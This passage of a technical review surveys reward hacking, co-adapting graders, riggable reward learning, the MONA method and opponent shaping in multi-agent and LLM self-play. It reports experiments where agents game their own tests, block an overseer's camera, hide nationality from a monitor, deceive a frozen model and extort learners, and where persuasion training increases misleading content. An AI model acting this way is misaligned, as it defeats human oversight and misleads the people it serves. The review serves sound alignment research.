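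Suppose a confident tone adds $\phi$ to an answer's score, and the policy uses that tone with probability $p$. Annotators learn to discount the tone as they see it more often, so after retraining $\phi=0.3-0.5p$. The average bonus is $p\,\phi(p)=0.3p-0.5p^2$. The naive gradient is $0.3-0.5p$, so with repeated retraining the policy settles at $p=0.6$, where the bonus is zero. The full gradient is $0.3-p$, so the policy settles at $p=0.3$, where a confident tone still adds 0.15 and the average bonus is 0.045.

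The arithmetic is the same as for the sceptical users, but a grader has a different job. The full-gradient policy uses the tone sparingly, which keeps the grader from learning to discount the tone fully. The policy's answers are overconfident less often, but the grader remains biased, and the policy benefits from the bias.

Comparison data also leave the response term partly undefined. They determine only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score would fit people's choices equally well. The example assigns a score of zero to an answer without the confident tone. If the zero point instead moved as the grader changed, the naive gradient would be the same but the response term would be different.

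### Giving the foresight to the grader

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *PARL*, also keep a term that ordinary training drops, but they give it to the grader. They describe training from human feedback as a problem with two levels. At the lower level, a policy learns to do as well as possible under the current reward model, which gives parameters $\theta^*(\phi)$. At the upper level, the designer chooses $\phi$ to predict people's choices between pairs of that policy's attempts at a task. If $U_\phi(\tau)$ is the log of the probability that the reward model gives to a person's choice about the pair $\tau$, the gradient for the designer is

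$$\nabla_\phi G=\mathbb{E}\big[U_\phi(\tau)\,\nabla_\phi\log p_{\theta^*(\phi)}(\tau)+\nabla_\phi U_\phi(\tau)\big]$$

Ordinary reward-model training uses only $\nabla_\phi U_\phi$, which improves the fit to data already collected. The other term accounts for the new policy, and therefore the new data, that a new reward model will produce. It corresponds to the term in the previous section of the derivation that accounts for how the grader changes in response to the policy.

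In game theory, this is a Stackelberg game. A leader commits to a move, anticipating how a follower will respond, and the follower then does the best it can. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes training from human feedback this way, with the designer of the reward model as leader and the policy as follower. On this view, reward hacking (getting a high reward in ways the designer didn't want) is the policy exploiting a mistake in the reward model the designer committed to.

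*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) instead makes both the leader and the follower policies that write answers. The follower sees the leader's answer and tries to write one that people prefer, so the leader has to write answers that are hard to improve on. People's preferences stay fixed, so neither player can gain by changing them.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested their method on simulated robots that walk, press buttons and open doors. An artificial teacher that made human-like errors compared the robots' attempts. The method needed up to 63% fewer samples than existing ones. In one example, the robot opened a door where a robot trained with an older method got stuck.

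Extending this to chatbots would be difficult. To find how the best policy changes when the reward changes, the method uses the second derivatives of expected reward with respect to every pair of policy parameters. For a model with 7 billion parameters, these form a matrix with about $5\times10^{19}$ entries, so developers would need a rough approximation.

The upper-level objective could also have an unwanted effect, because the designer scores better when people's choices are easier to predict. If people split 60–40 on the pairs the policy produces, the best achievable average of $U_\phi$ is −0.67, and if they split 90–10, it is −0.33. The extra term therefore favours reward models that produce policies whose attempts are easy to tell apart, whether or not those policies are good. The forecaster that made an event more predictable to reduce its own penalty had the same incentive.

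### Policies that shape their own grader's training data

A policy that looks ahead can gain by influencing the judgments that will train its grader. Suppose the policy expects a reward of 0.5 if next month's grader rewards accuracy and 0.9 if it rewards charm. The two are equally likely, so its expected reward is 0.7. Some answers would persuade annotators to favour charm for certain, but giving them lowers the reward by 0.1 under either grader. The policy should still give them, because they raise its expected reward to $0.9-0.1=0.8$. Yet they lower its score by both standards, from 0.9 to 0.8 for charm and from 0.5 to 0.4 for accuracy.

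*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) calls a learning process *riggable* if the agent can push its outcome, on average, towards a reward function the agent prefers. The paper shows that such an agent may follow a policy that is certain to reduce its reward under every reward function it might be learning. A process is *unriggable* if the agent can't shift the average outcome, and *uninfluenceable* if the learned reward depends only on facts outside the agent's control, so that learning it is like gathering evidence.

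*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes two ways to make a process uninfluenceable. In the first, the agent pursues what the user intended and treats the user's feedback only as evidence of that intent. The agent then has no reason to influence the feedback except to make it more informative. The second method scores the agent with the reward function the user would have produced if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy. This resembles the path-specific objective for recommender systems, which scores clicks by the preferences a user would have had under a default.

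For language models, the second remedy conflicts with the reason for retraining. A grader trained on a safe policy's answers has no examples of the new policy's tricks, which is how Meta's version 12 scored well with its reward model but poorly with users. Training the grader on judgments of the new policy's own answers fixes this, but it also lets the policy affect what the grader learns. In practice, developers accept this influence and rely on the naive gradient not to reward the policy for exerting it.

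### Four rounds of retraining

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested whether repeatedly retraining the grader stops a policy from overfitting to it. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human annotators. In each of four rounds, the latest policy produced pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, and the large model compared the answers in each pair. The researchers trained a much smaller reward model on these comparisons and used PPO to train a policy against it. They could then compare the small model's score with the large one's.

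In the first round, the large model's score rose and then collapsed, turning negative once the policy had moved far from where it started. Retraining prevented this collapse and narrowed the gap between the two scores. Most of the benefit came in the first three rounds, and some overfitting remained after the fourth despite everything the researchers tried.

Keeping the comparisons from all rounds gave the best results, partly because the last reward model learned from four times as many comparisons as the first. But using only the newest 1,000 also helped considerably, so fresh comparisons help by more than adding data.

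Restarting the policy from the original model each round was the most reliable choice. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the previous round's policy, the policy overfitted again in the second round and never recovered, even though the grader had improved. Retraining the grader can correct the reward for a bad habit, but a policy whose outputs have lost most of their variety may no longer produce the better answers that training would need to reinforce.

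The policies had only 410 million parameters, and the reward models had at most 160 million. More importantly, the stand-in for human annotators never changed. The experiment shows that a small grader can catch up with a fixed standard, but it can't show what happens when the policy's answers also mislead the people who set the standard.

### New exploits for old

An average gap can shrink even while the policy keeps finding new exploits. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) tested this on rubrics (written grading instructions). An adversary looks for a bad answer that the rubric scores above an honest one, the system adds a criterion to fix the problem, and the adversary attacks again. In 247 of 293 cases (84%), the adversary found a new exploit after the first repair.

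But the exploits gained less after each repair, and their average lead over the honest answer fell from 0.43 to 0.01 on a normalised scale. The honest answer scored higher on 0.1% of the tasks before repair and on 33% afterwards. This is a large improvement, but a bad answer still scored at least as well on two thirds of the tasks, so training on the repaired rubrics could still push a policy towards such answers.

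Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, make repairs while the policy trains. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 recent answers with their scores and looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage. It can add one penalty at a time to a list, and a second model checks every answer against the list. The reward becomes

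$$r_t(x,y)=r_{\text{RM}}(x,y)-0.5\times(\text{number of penalties that apply})$$

The system drops a penalty when no sampled answer triggers it any more. The list of penalties, and therefore the reward, depends on the answers the policy has been giving, but the update still treats the current list as fixed.

The researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on mental-health counselling and on short stories, and scored it on outside benchmarks. Each cell shows the average score over roughly the last 50 steps, with the best score at any point in brackets.

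| Training reward | Counselling benchmark | Writing benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.39 (3.69) | 56.0 (58.9) |
| With evolving penalties | 3.84 (3.92) | 60.8 (62.1) |

The reward model gave higher scores to the policies trained without penalties. About 60% of their counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost all their stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Neither pattern does much harm in a single answer, so a grader that scores answers one at a time would have difficulty detecting the repetition.

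Baldo and colleagues also retrained the reward model on the habits they had found. The policy still learned to exploit it, and adding penalties still helped. Even with the penalties, the most common habits persisted at low rates to the end. Across these experiments, then, overfitting shrank but did not disappear, and in the rubric experiment much of the remaining overfitting was new.

### Graders that learn at every step

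Other methods update the grader's parameters alongside the policy's. *CoRe* (2026), a method for training video generators, keeps refitting the reward model on the generator's current videos. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) updates a language model's grader at every training step, using groups of answers from the current policy.

Updating the grader helps only if the updates contain information that the policy can't distort. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses mathematics problems with known answers to get this information. At each step, a simple program picks one of the policy's correct solutions, and another language model rewrites it to reach a wrong answer. The reward model then learns to score the original above the rewrite. In a test, the program recognised only 63% of correct solutions, but 96% of the solutions it accepted were correct, so the reward model is rarely trained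 on a wrong solution labelled as correct.

Hong and colleagues report a gain of 0.54% in average accuracy for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. This gain is small, perhaps because the examples of wrong answers come from a different model. If the policy finds its own way to make a wrong answer look right, the reward model's training data may never include that trick labelled as wrong.

Most chatbot answers have no such program to check them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that graders trained only on the model's own signals often don't become reliable, and that outside human preferences are still necessary. It also warns that a policy and a grader that adapt to each other may settle on a less visible form of reward hacking. That outcome could be performatively stable, as defined earlier. The policy would be the best available for its grader, the grader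 would fit the judgments it receives, and nothing in the loop would show that those judgments are wrong.

A better grader may need less updating. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compared fixed model judges that reason before scoring with ones that don't. Policies trained with judges that don't reason showed severe reward hacking. Policies trained with reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters scored increasingly well with both their own judge and a much larger one. But their scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then very fast, which suggests they had discovered a strategy. That strategy might be to write better or to exploit a weakness the judges share, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

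*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) also freezes its judge, which is weaker than the policy, but helps it by having two copies of the policy argue against each other. Each copy then has a reason to point out the other's mistakes. The study measures reward hacking by whether the judge's verdicts become less accurate during training.

### Rewarding foresight instead of results

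All of these methods need somebody to notice what the policy is doing wrong. *MONA*, the Google DeepMind method that hides the incentive to pursue later rewards, is meant for cases where nobody can. It trains an agent to maximise, at each step,

$$r^{I}(s_t,a_t)+r^{A}(s_t,a_t)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's advance estimate of how much the action will help later on. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that look sensible to the overseer.

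The DeepMind researchers prove that an agent trained this way has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It therefore gains nothing by using one step to weaken the checks it will face in the next.

*MONA* reports experiments in three small environments. In the first, a Gemini model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, and its second reward depended on passing its own tests. Suppose the model later passes 90% of its tests if they are easy and 60% if they are thorough, and both kinds earn the same reward when written. Ordinary training counts the later reward when it trains the test-writing step, so it favours easy tests by 0.3, while the *MONA* method favours neither. In the experiment, ordinary training produced easy tests, high rewards and bad programs. The model trained with *MONA* earned less reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of high-quality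 tests.

In the second environment, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision. With ordinary training, the summaries conveyed nationality through their tone without ever naming it, and the monitor didn't detect this. With *MONA*, changing the nationality didn't change the decisions, and the model performed about as well as possible without that information.

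The third environment is a grid where an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, but can earn more reward by blocking a camera and then pushing in two boxes. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports from the original project's published data that the ordinary agent blocked the camera 91.5% of the time, while the *MONA* agent never did and completed the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

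Heath replaced that overseer, which had perfect foresight, with one that had learned from examples. The best version again produced no cheating, but the agent did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. Training lasted at most about 3,000 steps, compared with roughly a million in the original, so the result mostly shows that the agent had learned little. It leaves open whether a learned overseer would stay safe once the agent became competent.

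The method inevitably loses some performance. The DeepMind researchers cite "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts at first thought it was a mistake, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. Lengthening the agent's horizon recovers some performance, but in the grid it also made cheating more likely. The researchers don't recommend *MONA* for current systems, where they think monitoring and fixing the reward is enough.

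Using real results to improve the overseer's estimates can undo the protection. In one version of the loan experiment, the researchers based approval on what a frozen copy of the decision-making model did with each summary. The agent soon learned to hint at nationality in a way the frozen copy detected, and the cheating returned.

The most important objection for chatbots is that *MONA* does nothing to prevent persuasion within a single step. The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval it will receive, and the DeepMind researchers say this includes making a human rater believe that an action will turn out well. Letting the agent explain its action could help the rater judge it, but also makes such persuasion more likely. The researchers say the method can't fix sycophancy. If each reply is its own step, as in Meta's training, ordinary training already looks no further ahead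 than *MONA* does, so the outcome depends on the rater.

Shorter steps can make each action easier to judge, but they don't help a rater who finds a wrong answer convincing. If developers use that rater's approvals to train an overseer model, the model learns the rater's mistake. This can happen even if no update rewards the policy for influencing the overseer, because the policy was already rewarded for the persuasive answer when the rater approved it.

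## Self-play against opponents that learn

Developers usually freeze a grader while a policy trains against it. In self-play, where a model trains against a copy of itself or another learner, both sides can change at every update. Each player's policy is part of the other's environment, and each learns from the other's behaviour. A naive learner treats its opponent as fixed.

### Why naive learners go round in circles

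Matching pennies is the simplest game in which this goes wrong. Two players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the choices match and loses 1 if they differ. Let $p$ and $q$ be their probabilities of choosing heads, and let $x=2p-1$ and $y=2q-1$, so that $x$ and $y$ run from −1 (always tails) to 1 (always heads). Player 1's expected reward is $xy$ and player 2's is $-xy$. The only equilibrium is $x=y=0$, where both players choose heads half the time.

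Suppose both players follow the naive gradient at the same time with step size $\eta$. The derivative of $xy$ with respect to $p$ is $2y$, so $p$ rises by $2\eta y$ and $x$ by $4\eta y$. Player 2's update has the opposite sign:

$$x_{\text{new}}=x+4\eta y,\qquad y_{\text{new}}=y-4\eta x$$

When these are squared and added, the cross terms cancel, leaving

$$x_{\text{new}}^2+y_{\text{new}}^2=(1+16\eta^2)(x^2+y^2)$$

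Every step therefore takes the players further from equilibrium. With $\eta=0.05$, the squared distance grows by 4% per step, and the distance itself doubles in about 35 steps. If player 2 plays heads more often than tails, player 1 learns to play heads, player 2 switches to tails, and player 1 follows. Each update improves a player's policy against the opponent as it was before the update. Smaller steps slow the outward spiral, but even in the limit of infinitely small steps the players would circle the equilibrium without getting closer to it.

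One remedy is to use the average of a player's past policies instead of the latest one. Since $x$ changes by $4\eta y$ at each step, the sum of $y$ over $T$ steps is $(x_T-x_0)/4\eta$. As long as $x$ stays between −1 and 1, the average of $y$ is at most $1/(2\eta T)$ from zero. With $\eta=0.005$ and a starting distance of 0.1, the players are about 0.74 from equilibrium after 10,000 steps, but their average leans are within 0.01 of it. A player can use this average by picking one of its past policies at random before each game, which makes it almost unpredictable. Averaging helps only when the policies circle a good outcome, and if two learners settle on mutual defection, their average policies defect too.

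Training against a pool of past opponents uses the same fact. After a full cycle, the pool contains about as many opponents that lean towards heads as towards tails, so neither choice has an advantage against it. Training against the pool also discourages policies that beat the newest opponent but lose to older ones. The latest policy may still swing between heads and tails, because a player that responds to its opponent's history responds late to changes.

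Regularization changes the reward, for example by subtracting $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}$ times each player's squared lean from that player's reward. The growth factor then becomes $(1-4\eta\lambda)^2+16\eta^2$. With $\eta=0.05$ and $\lambda=0.2$, this is about 0.96, so the players now spiral inwards. The penalty pulls them towards equal probabilities, which happen to be the equilibrium of this game. In most games, it would pull them somewhat away from the original equilibrium.

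### Looking ahead to the opponent's next update

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, changed the gradient instead. Their method, LOLA, evaluates a player's policy against the opponent as it will be after its next update. Let $V_1$ and $V_2$ be the two players' expected rewards, and suppose that player 2 is naive and takes a step $\Delta\theta_2=\alpha\nabla_2V_2$, where $\nabla_2$ is the gradient with respect to player 2's parameters. For a small step,

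$$V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2+\Delta\theta_2)\approx V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2)+(\Delta\theta_2)^{\top}\nabla_2V_1$$

Player 1's parameters affect both factors in the last term, so the product rule gives

$$\underbrace{\nabla_1V_1}_{\text{naive gradient}}+\underbrace{\alpha\,(\nabla_1\nabla_2V_2)\,\nabla_2V_1}_{\text{shaping}}+\underbrace{\alpha\,(\nabla_1\nabla_2V_1)\,\nabla_2V_2}_{\text{dropped by LOLA}}$$

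In the shaping term, $\nabla_2V_1$ gives the changes in the opponent's policy that would help player 1, and $\nabla_1\nabla_2V_2$ gives the effect of player 1's policy on the opponent's next step. Their product moves player 1 towards policies that lead the opponent to learn in ways that help player 1. It is a response term for an environment that is itself a learner. The last term adapts player 1's policy to the opponent's expected next step. Foerster and colleagues left it out to focus on shaping.

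In matching pennies, the shaping term changes $x$ by $-16\eta\alpha x$ per step. The penalty above has the same effect when $\lambda=4\alpha$, so a look-ahead of $\alpha=0.05$ also makes the players spiral inwards. The shaping term discourages player 1 from favouring heads because player 2 will learn to exploit it, so equal probabilities don't have to be chosen as the target, as they do with the penalty.

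Foerster and colleagues tested a repeated version of the game in which players remember the last round. With exact gradients, pairs of naive learners never reached the equilibrium, while LOLA pairs played it 98.8% of the time. With gradients estimated from sampled games, naive pairs played it 13.2% of the time and LOLA pairs 93.2%.

### Learning to reciprocate

LOLA's better-known result is in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two cooperators get −1 each and two defectors get −2 each. A lone defector gets 0 and the player who cooperated gets −3. Cooperating therefore always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 in that round and raises the other player's by 2. Over 50 training runs with exact gradients, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 per round, which is almost constant defection. LOLA pairs averaged −1.06 and mostly learned tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies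 the other player's last move.

A small calculation shows why shaping favours reciprocity. Suppose player 2's chance of cooperating is higher by $r$ after player 1 cooperates than after player 1 defects. By cooperating, player 1 loses 1 now and gains an expected $2r$ in the next round. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.96, cooperating gives player 1 a higher return once $r$ exceeds about 0.52. If player 2 becomes more responsive, it can therefore turn player 1's gradient from defection to cooperation. The shaping term includes this effect in player 2's gradient, whereas a naive player 2 ignores it because player 1 changes only after the update.

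LOLA also worked with neural networks in the Coin Game, where two players collect red and blue coins on a small grid. A player earns a point for any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses two points. Naive learners took coins of either colour indiscriminately. For LOLA learners, about 80% of the coins they took were their own colour when they could read each other's parameters, and about 60% were when they had to estimate the parameters from behaviour. The second figure is more realistic, since most real opponents would not share their parameters.

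### Longer look-ahead and extortion

LOLA looks one update ahead. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, derived the gradient for a chain of $L$ updates by both players. Let $\theta_1^\ell$ and $\theta_2^\ell$ be the players' parameters after $\ell$ updates, $\tau_\ell$ the games they then play, and $G(\tau_L)$ player 1's return at the end of the chain. The gradient with respect to player 1's *initial* parameters is

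$$\mathbb{E}\Big[G(\tau_L)\Big(\underbrace{\nabla\log\pi(\tau_0\mid\theta_1^0)}_{\text{current policy}}+\underbrace{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\nabla\log\pi(\tau_\ell\mid\theta_1^\ell)}_{\text{own learning}}+\underbrace{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\nabla\log\pi(\tau_\ell\mid\theta_2^\ell)}_{\text{peer learning}}\Big)\Big]$$

An earlier method included the first two terms but assumed the player couldn't affect the opponent's learning. In a zero-sum game with the same form as matching pennies, Kim and colleagues found that the player got worse as training went on when they left out the peer-learning term, but converged smoothly to a winning strategy when they used the full formula. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026) reinterprets the same gradient as a way to steer learning towards a chosen equilibrium, by first reaching a region from which ordinary learning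 leads there.

Differentiating through many updates soon becomes impractical. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by treating each episode as one move in a larger game. After every episode, the opponent updates as usual and the paper's method, M-FOS, chooses the policy for the next episode without needing a formula for the opponent's learning rule. Training maximises total reward over 100 episodes, so M-FOS can give up reward early to change what the opponent learns.

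Lu and colleagues compared the methods in the prisoner's dilemma above and in Chicken. In their version of Chicken, two players drive at each other. If only one swerves, it loses 1 and the other gains 1; if neither swerves, both lose 100. Each cell gives the first player's average reward, then the second's.

| First player | Second player | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Naive | −1.98, −1.98 | 0.00, 0.00 |
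| LOLA | Naive | −1.30, −1.52 | 0.94, −0.97 |
| LOLA | LOLA | −1.09, −1.09 | −85.96, −85.96 |
| M-FOS | Naive | −0.51, −2.14 | 0.97, −1.03 |
| M-FOS | M-FOS | −1.01, −1.01 | −0.01, −0.01 |

LOLA gains at the expense of a naive learner in Chicken, but in the prisoner's dilemma it leaves the naive learner better off than playing another naive learner would. M-FOS leaves the naive learner in the prisoner's dilemma worse off than if it had always defected, which would have earned it at least −2.

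This goes further than *extortion*, a kind of strategy that Press and Dyson described in 2012. An extortioner responds so that the other player does best by cooperating, but the extortioner gets most of the benefit. M-FOS first played tit-for-tat until the naive learner had become cooperative. It then alternated between an extortionate policy and plain defection, which worked because the learner needs several updates to find its best reply. Against an opponent that always found its best reply at once, M-FOS still earned −0.71, with a policy close to Press and Dyson's.

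Foerster and colleagues found no gain from exploiting LOLA with a version that looked one level deeper, and suggested that a pair of LOLA learners might be stable among gradient-based methods. M-FOS later earned −0.73 against LOLA's −2.09 with the better of two optimisers, but with the other, both players earned about −1.

### When both sides shape

The crash in Chicken happens because each LOLA learner assumes that the other is naive and will give way. Each therefore drives straight on to teach the other to swerve. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant" and notes that it may explain why LOLA can move away from stable solutions it should preserve. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) gives a similar diagnosis and finds that restoring the term LOLA dropped is key to stable shaping.

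Mutual shaping can work well in the prisoner's dilemma, but it depends on how training starts. Lu and colleagues first trained M-FOS only against naive learners, then gradually replaced them with other M-FOS players. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) explain why this helps in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*. A shaper learns to extort naive learners because extortion earns more against them than defection does. Cooperation is the best reply to an extortionate policy, so when two extortioners meet, each pushes the other towards cooperation.

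The experiments support each step. Shapers that initially always defected learned to extort naive learners, and extortioners trained against each other became cooperative. Mixed groups of shapers and naive learners also reached cooperation, but groups of only shapers remained in mutual defection. In such a group, no agent updates during the period that a shaper observes, so shapers get no evidence that their behaviour affects what others learn.

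Looking further ahead doesn't always help either. Pairs of LOLA learners cooperated when they looked a few steps ahead but earned little when they looked many steps ahead. Meulemans and colleagues found that the learners in the low-earning pairs were trying to extort each other and had not simply learned to defect.

Their own training method treats the opponent's updates as part of a longer episode, so the classical policy gradient theorem applies. A naive opponent usually learns from a batch of games played in parallel, so an action in one game affects the opponent's later behaviour in all of them. The method therefore credits each action with later rewards across the whole batch. When the researchers left this out, the mixed groups fell back into defection.

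Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, removed the separate group of naive learners. They trained small sequence models, which can adapt to an opponent during a 100-round game without changing their parameters. Half the games were against another learner and half against a randomly chosen fixed strategy, with no label identifying the opponent. Ordinary policy-gradient training then led to cooperation. When the models were given the opponent's identity, or played only other learners, they ended in mutual defection.

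Playing against the fixed strategies rewarded the models for adapting within each game, and this adaptation made them open to extortion. When Weis and colleagues froze one of the adaptive models and trained a new one against it, the new model learned to extort it. When they trained two of these extorting models against each other, both became more cooperative. Because the opponent adapts within the episode, the standard gradient already rewards shaping that adaptation.

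### Language models that shape and exploit

Language models can play both roles too. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained two copies of a Google model with 2 billion parameters. The opponent updated after every episode of 20 rounds. The shaper updated only after five episodes, to maximise its total reward over all of them, and also saw a running count of past outcomes.

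When two naive learners played the prisoner's dilemma, both ended up defecting and earned 1 each on this study's scale. When one player was a shaper, it earned 3.96 and its opponent earned 0.10. The opponent could have earned about 1 by defecting, but perhaps it defected so rarely by then that it had few examples to learn from.

The same method helped both players in the stag hunt, where hunting a stag together earns the most but hunting a hare alone is safer. Nine out of ten naive pairs ended up hunting hares, and the average reward was 1.30. With a shaper, both players earned 3.96. In another test, Garcia Segura and colleagues changed the shaper's reward function in the prisoner's dilemma so that mutual cooperation earned it more than exploitation. They left the opponent's reward function unchanged, and the opponent now earned 2.86.

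Together these results suggest that shaping teaches the opponent whatever raises the shaper's own reward, whether that is cooperating or giving in to extortion. The opponent benefits when its interests coincide with the shaper's, or when it can reduce the shaper's reward for exploiting it. A naive learner facing a shaper in the prisoner's dilemma has neither protection. LOLA extracted much less from naive learners than M-FOS did in the same game, probably partly because of its short look-ahead.

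In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested whether the social habits that language models learn from human text would prevent the usual shift toward defection. The habits did not prevent it, and models from several families, including those that began by cooperating, became greedy when they trained in self-play with a version of GRPO.

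In Trust-and-Split, one of the games, the players exchange messages and then propose how many coins to take. Each holds a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 while the other values it at 1. Both do best over many rounds if they report their hands honestly and let the winner have the coins.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against a frozen copy of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B running with low reasoning effort. The smaller model's reward rose while the larger one's fell. In some conversations the smaller model claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins, and the larger model accepted this. Because the larger model's weights were fixed, the naive gradient was enough to teach the smaller model to deceive it.

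To train models that cooperate without being easy to exploit, Piche and colleagues used a method called Advantage Alignment. It needs no second derivatives, which would be too expensive for a large model. Player 1's usual advantage at step $t$ becomes

$$A_1(t)+\beta\gamma\,A_2(t)\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A_1(k)$$

If recent rounds have gone well for player 1, the sum is positive and training reinforces actions that help player 2, while if they have gone badly, it reinforces actions that hurt player 2. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, models trained this way had an average payoff of 2.96. Without the extra term, models defected against each other, for a payoff of 1.0. In Trust-and-Split, a new model learned to cooperate when trained against a frozen model that had been trained with the extra term.

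The result isn't fully reliable, since two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play. The models also somewhat exploited unconditional cooperators in Trust-and-Split, earning 44.9 to the cooperators' 37.1. Training requires the other player's advantages, which a competing company is unlikely to provide.

Piche and colleagues also trained against a pool of past opponents. In a version of the splitting game without messages, models trained with both the pool and Advantage Alignment earned 111. Removing either the pool or the alignment term reduced this to 83. A varied set of opponents can stabilise learning, but in these games it did not lead naive learners to reciprocate.

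### Competing for an audience that stays the same

Companies often compete for a third party's approval rather than directly against each other. El and Zou trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people, who compared two messages about the same product, candidate or news story. The model then learned to imitate the message the majority preferred. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

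The table shows the second version. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the original minus 50%. GPT-4o judged which messages were misleading.

| Task | Model | Gain in win rate | Misleading before | Misleading after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | +0.5 points | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | +5.9 points | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | +3.0 points | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | +4.9 points | 5.08% | 6.41% |
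| Social media | Qwen | +7.5 points | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | +2.4 points | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Training usually increased misleading content, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Another changed a bombing's reported death toll from at least 78 to 80. But Llama's social media posts became less misleading and won more often, so approval and accuracy don't always conflict.

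The headline figures make the trade-off look more consistent than it was. The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but those numbers come from different training methods. For elections, it pairs one model's gain in votes with the other model's rise in disinformation. Some large percentages also describe small absolute changes, such as Qwen's 40% increase in misleading sales pitches, which is about four extra pitches in a thousand.

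The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, income and similar facts instead of by biography, misleading sales pitches and populist election messages still became more common on average. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour on social media fell slightly.

The approval carried over to people in one test. Human raters preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, close to its win rate with the simulated audience. But the raters judged only the descriptions and could not buy a product and find that a claim was false.

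The simulated audience never learned, because its members kept the same descriptions throughout and had no memory of earlier false claims. There was also no rival that learned separately, because both competing messages came from the model in training. The experiment therefore measures how a model adapts to a fixed audience's tastes, and provides little evidence about a market where buyers and sellers adapt to each other. El and Zou note that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrications, which might reduce the problem.

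A sceptical audience would restrain competing sellers less than it restrains a single one. In the earlier example of sceptical users, flattery earned $0.8-0.5p$ and candour 0.6. Suppose exaggerated sales claims work the same way, but buyers can't tell $N$ sellers apart, so their trust depends on how often sellers exaggerate *on average*. A seller that accounts for the buyers' response then bears only $1/N$ of the lost trust that it causes. If all the sellers follow their own full gradients, they settle at

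$$p=\frac{0.4N}{N+1}$$

A single seller exaggerates 20% of the time, and ten sellers do so about 36% of the time. As the number of sellers grows, the rate approaches 40%, the same as for sellers that ignore the buyers' response.
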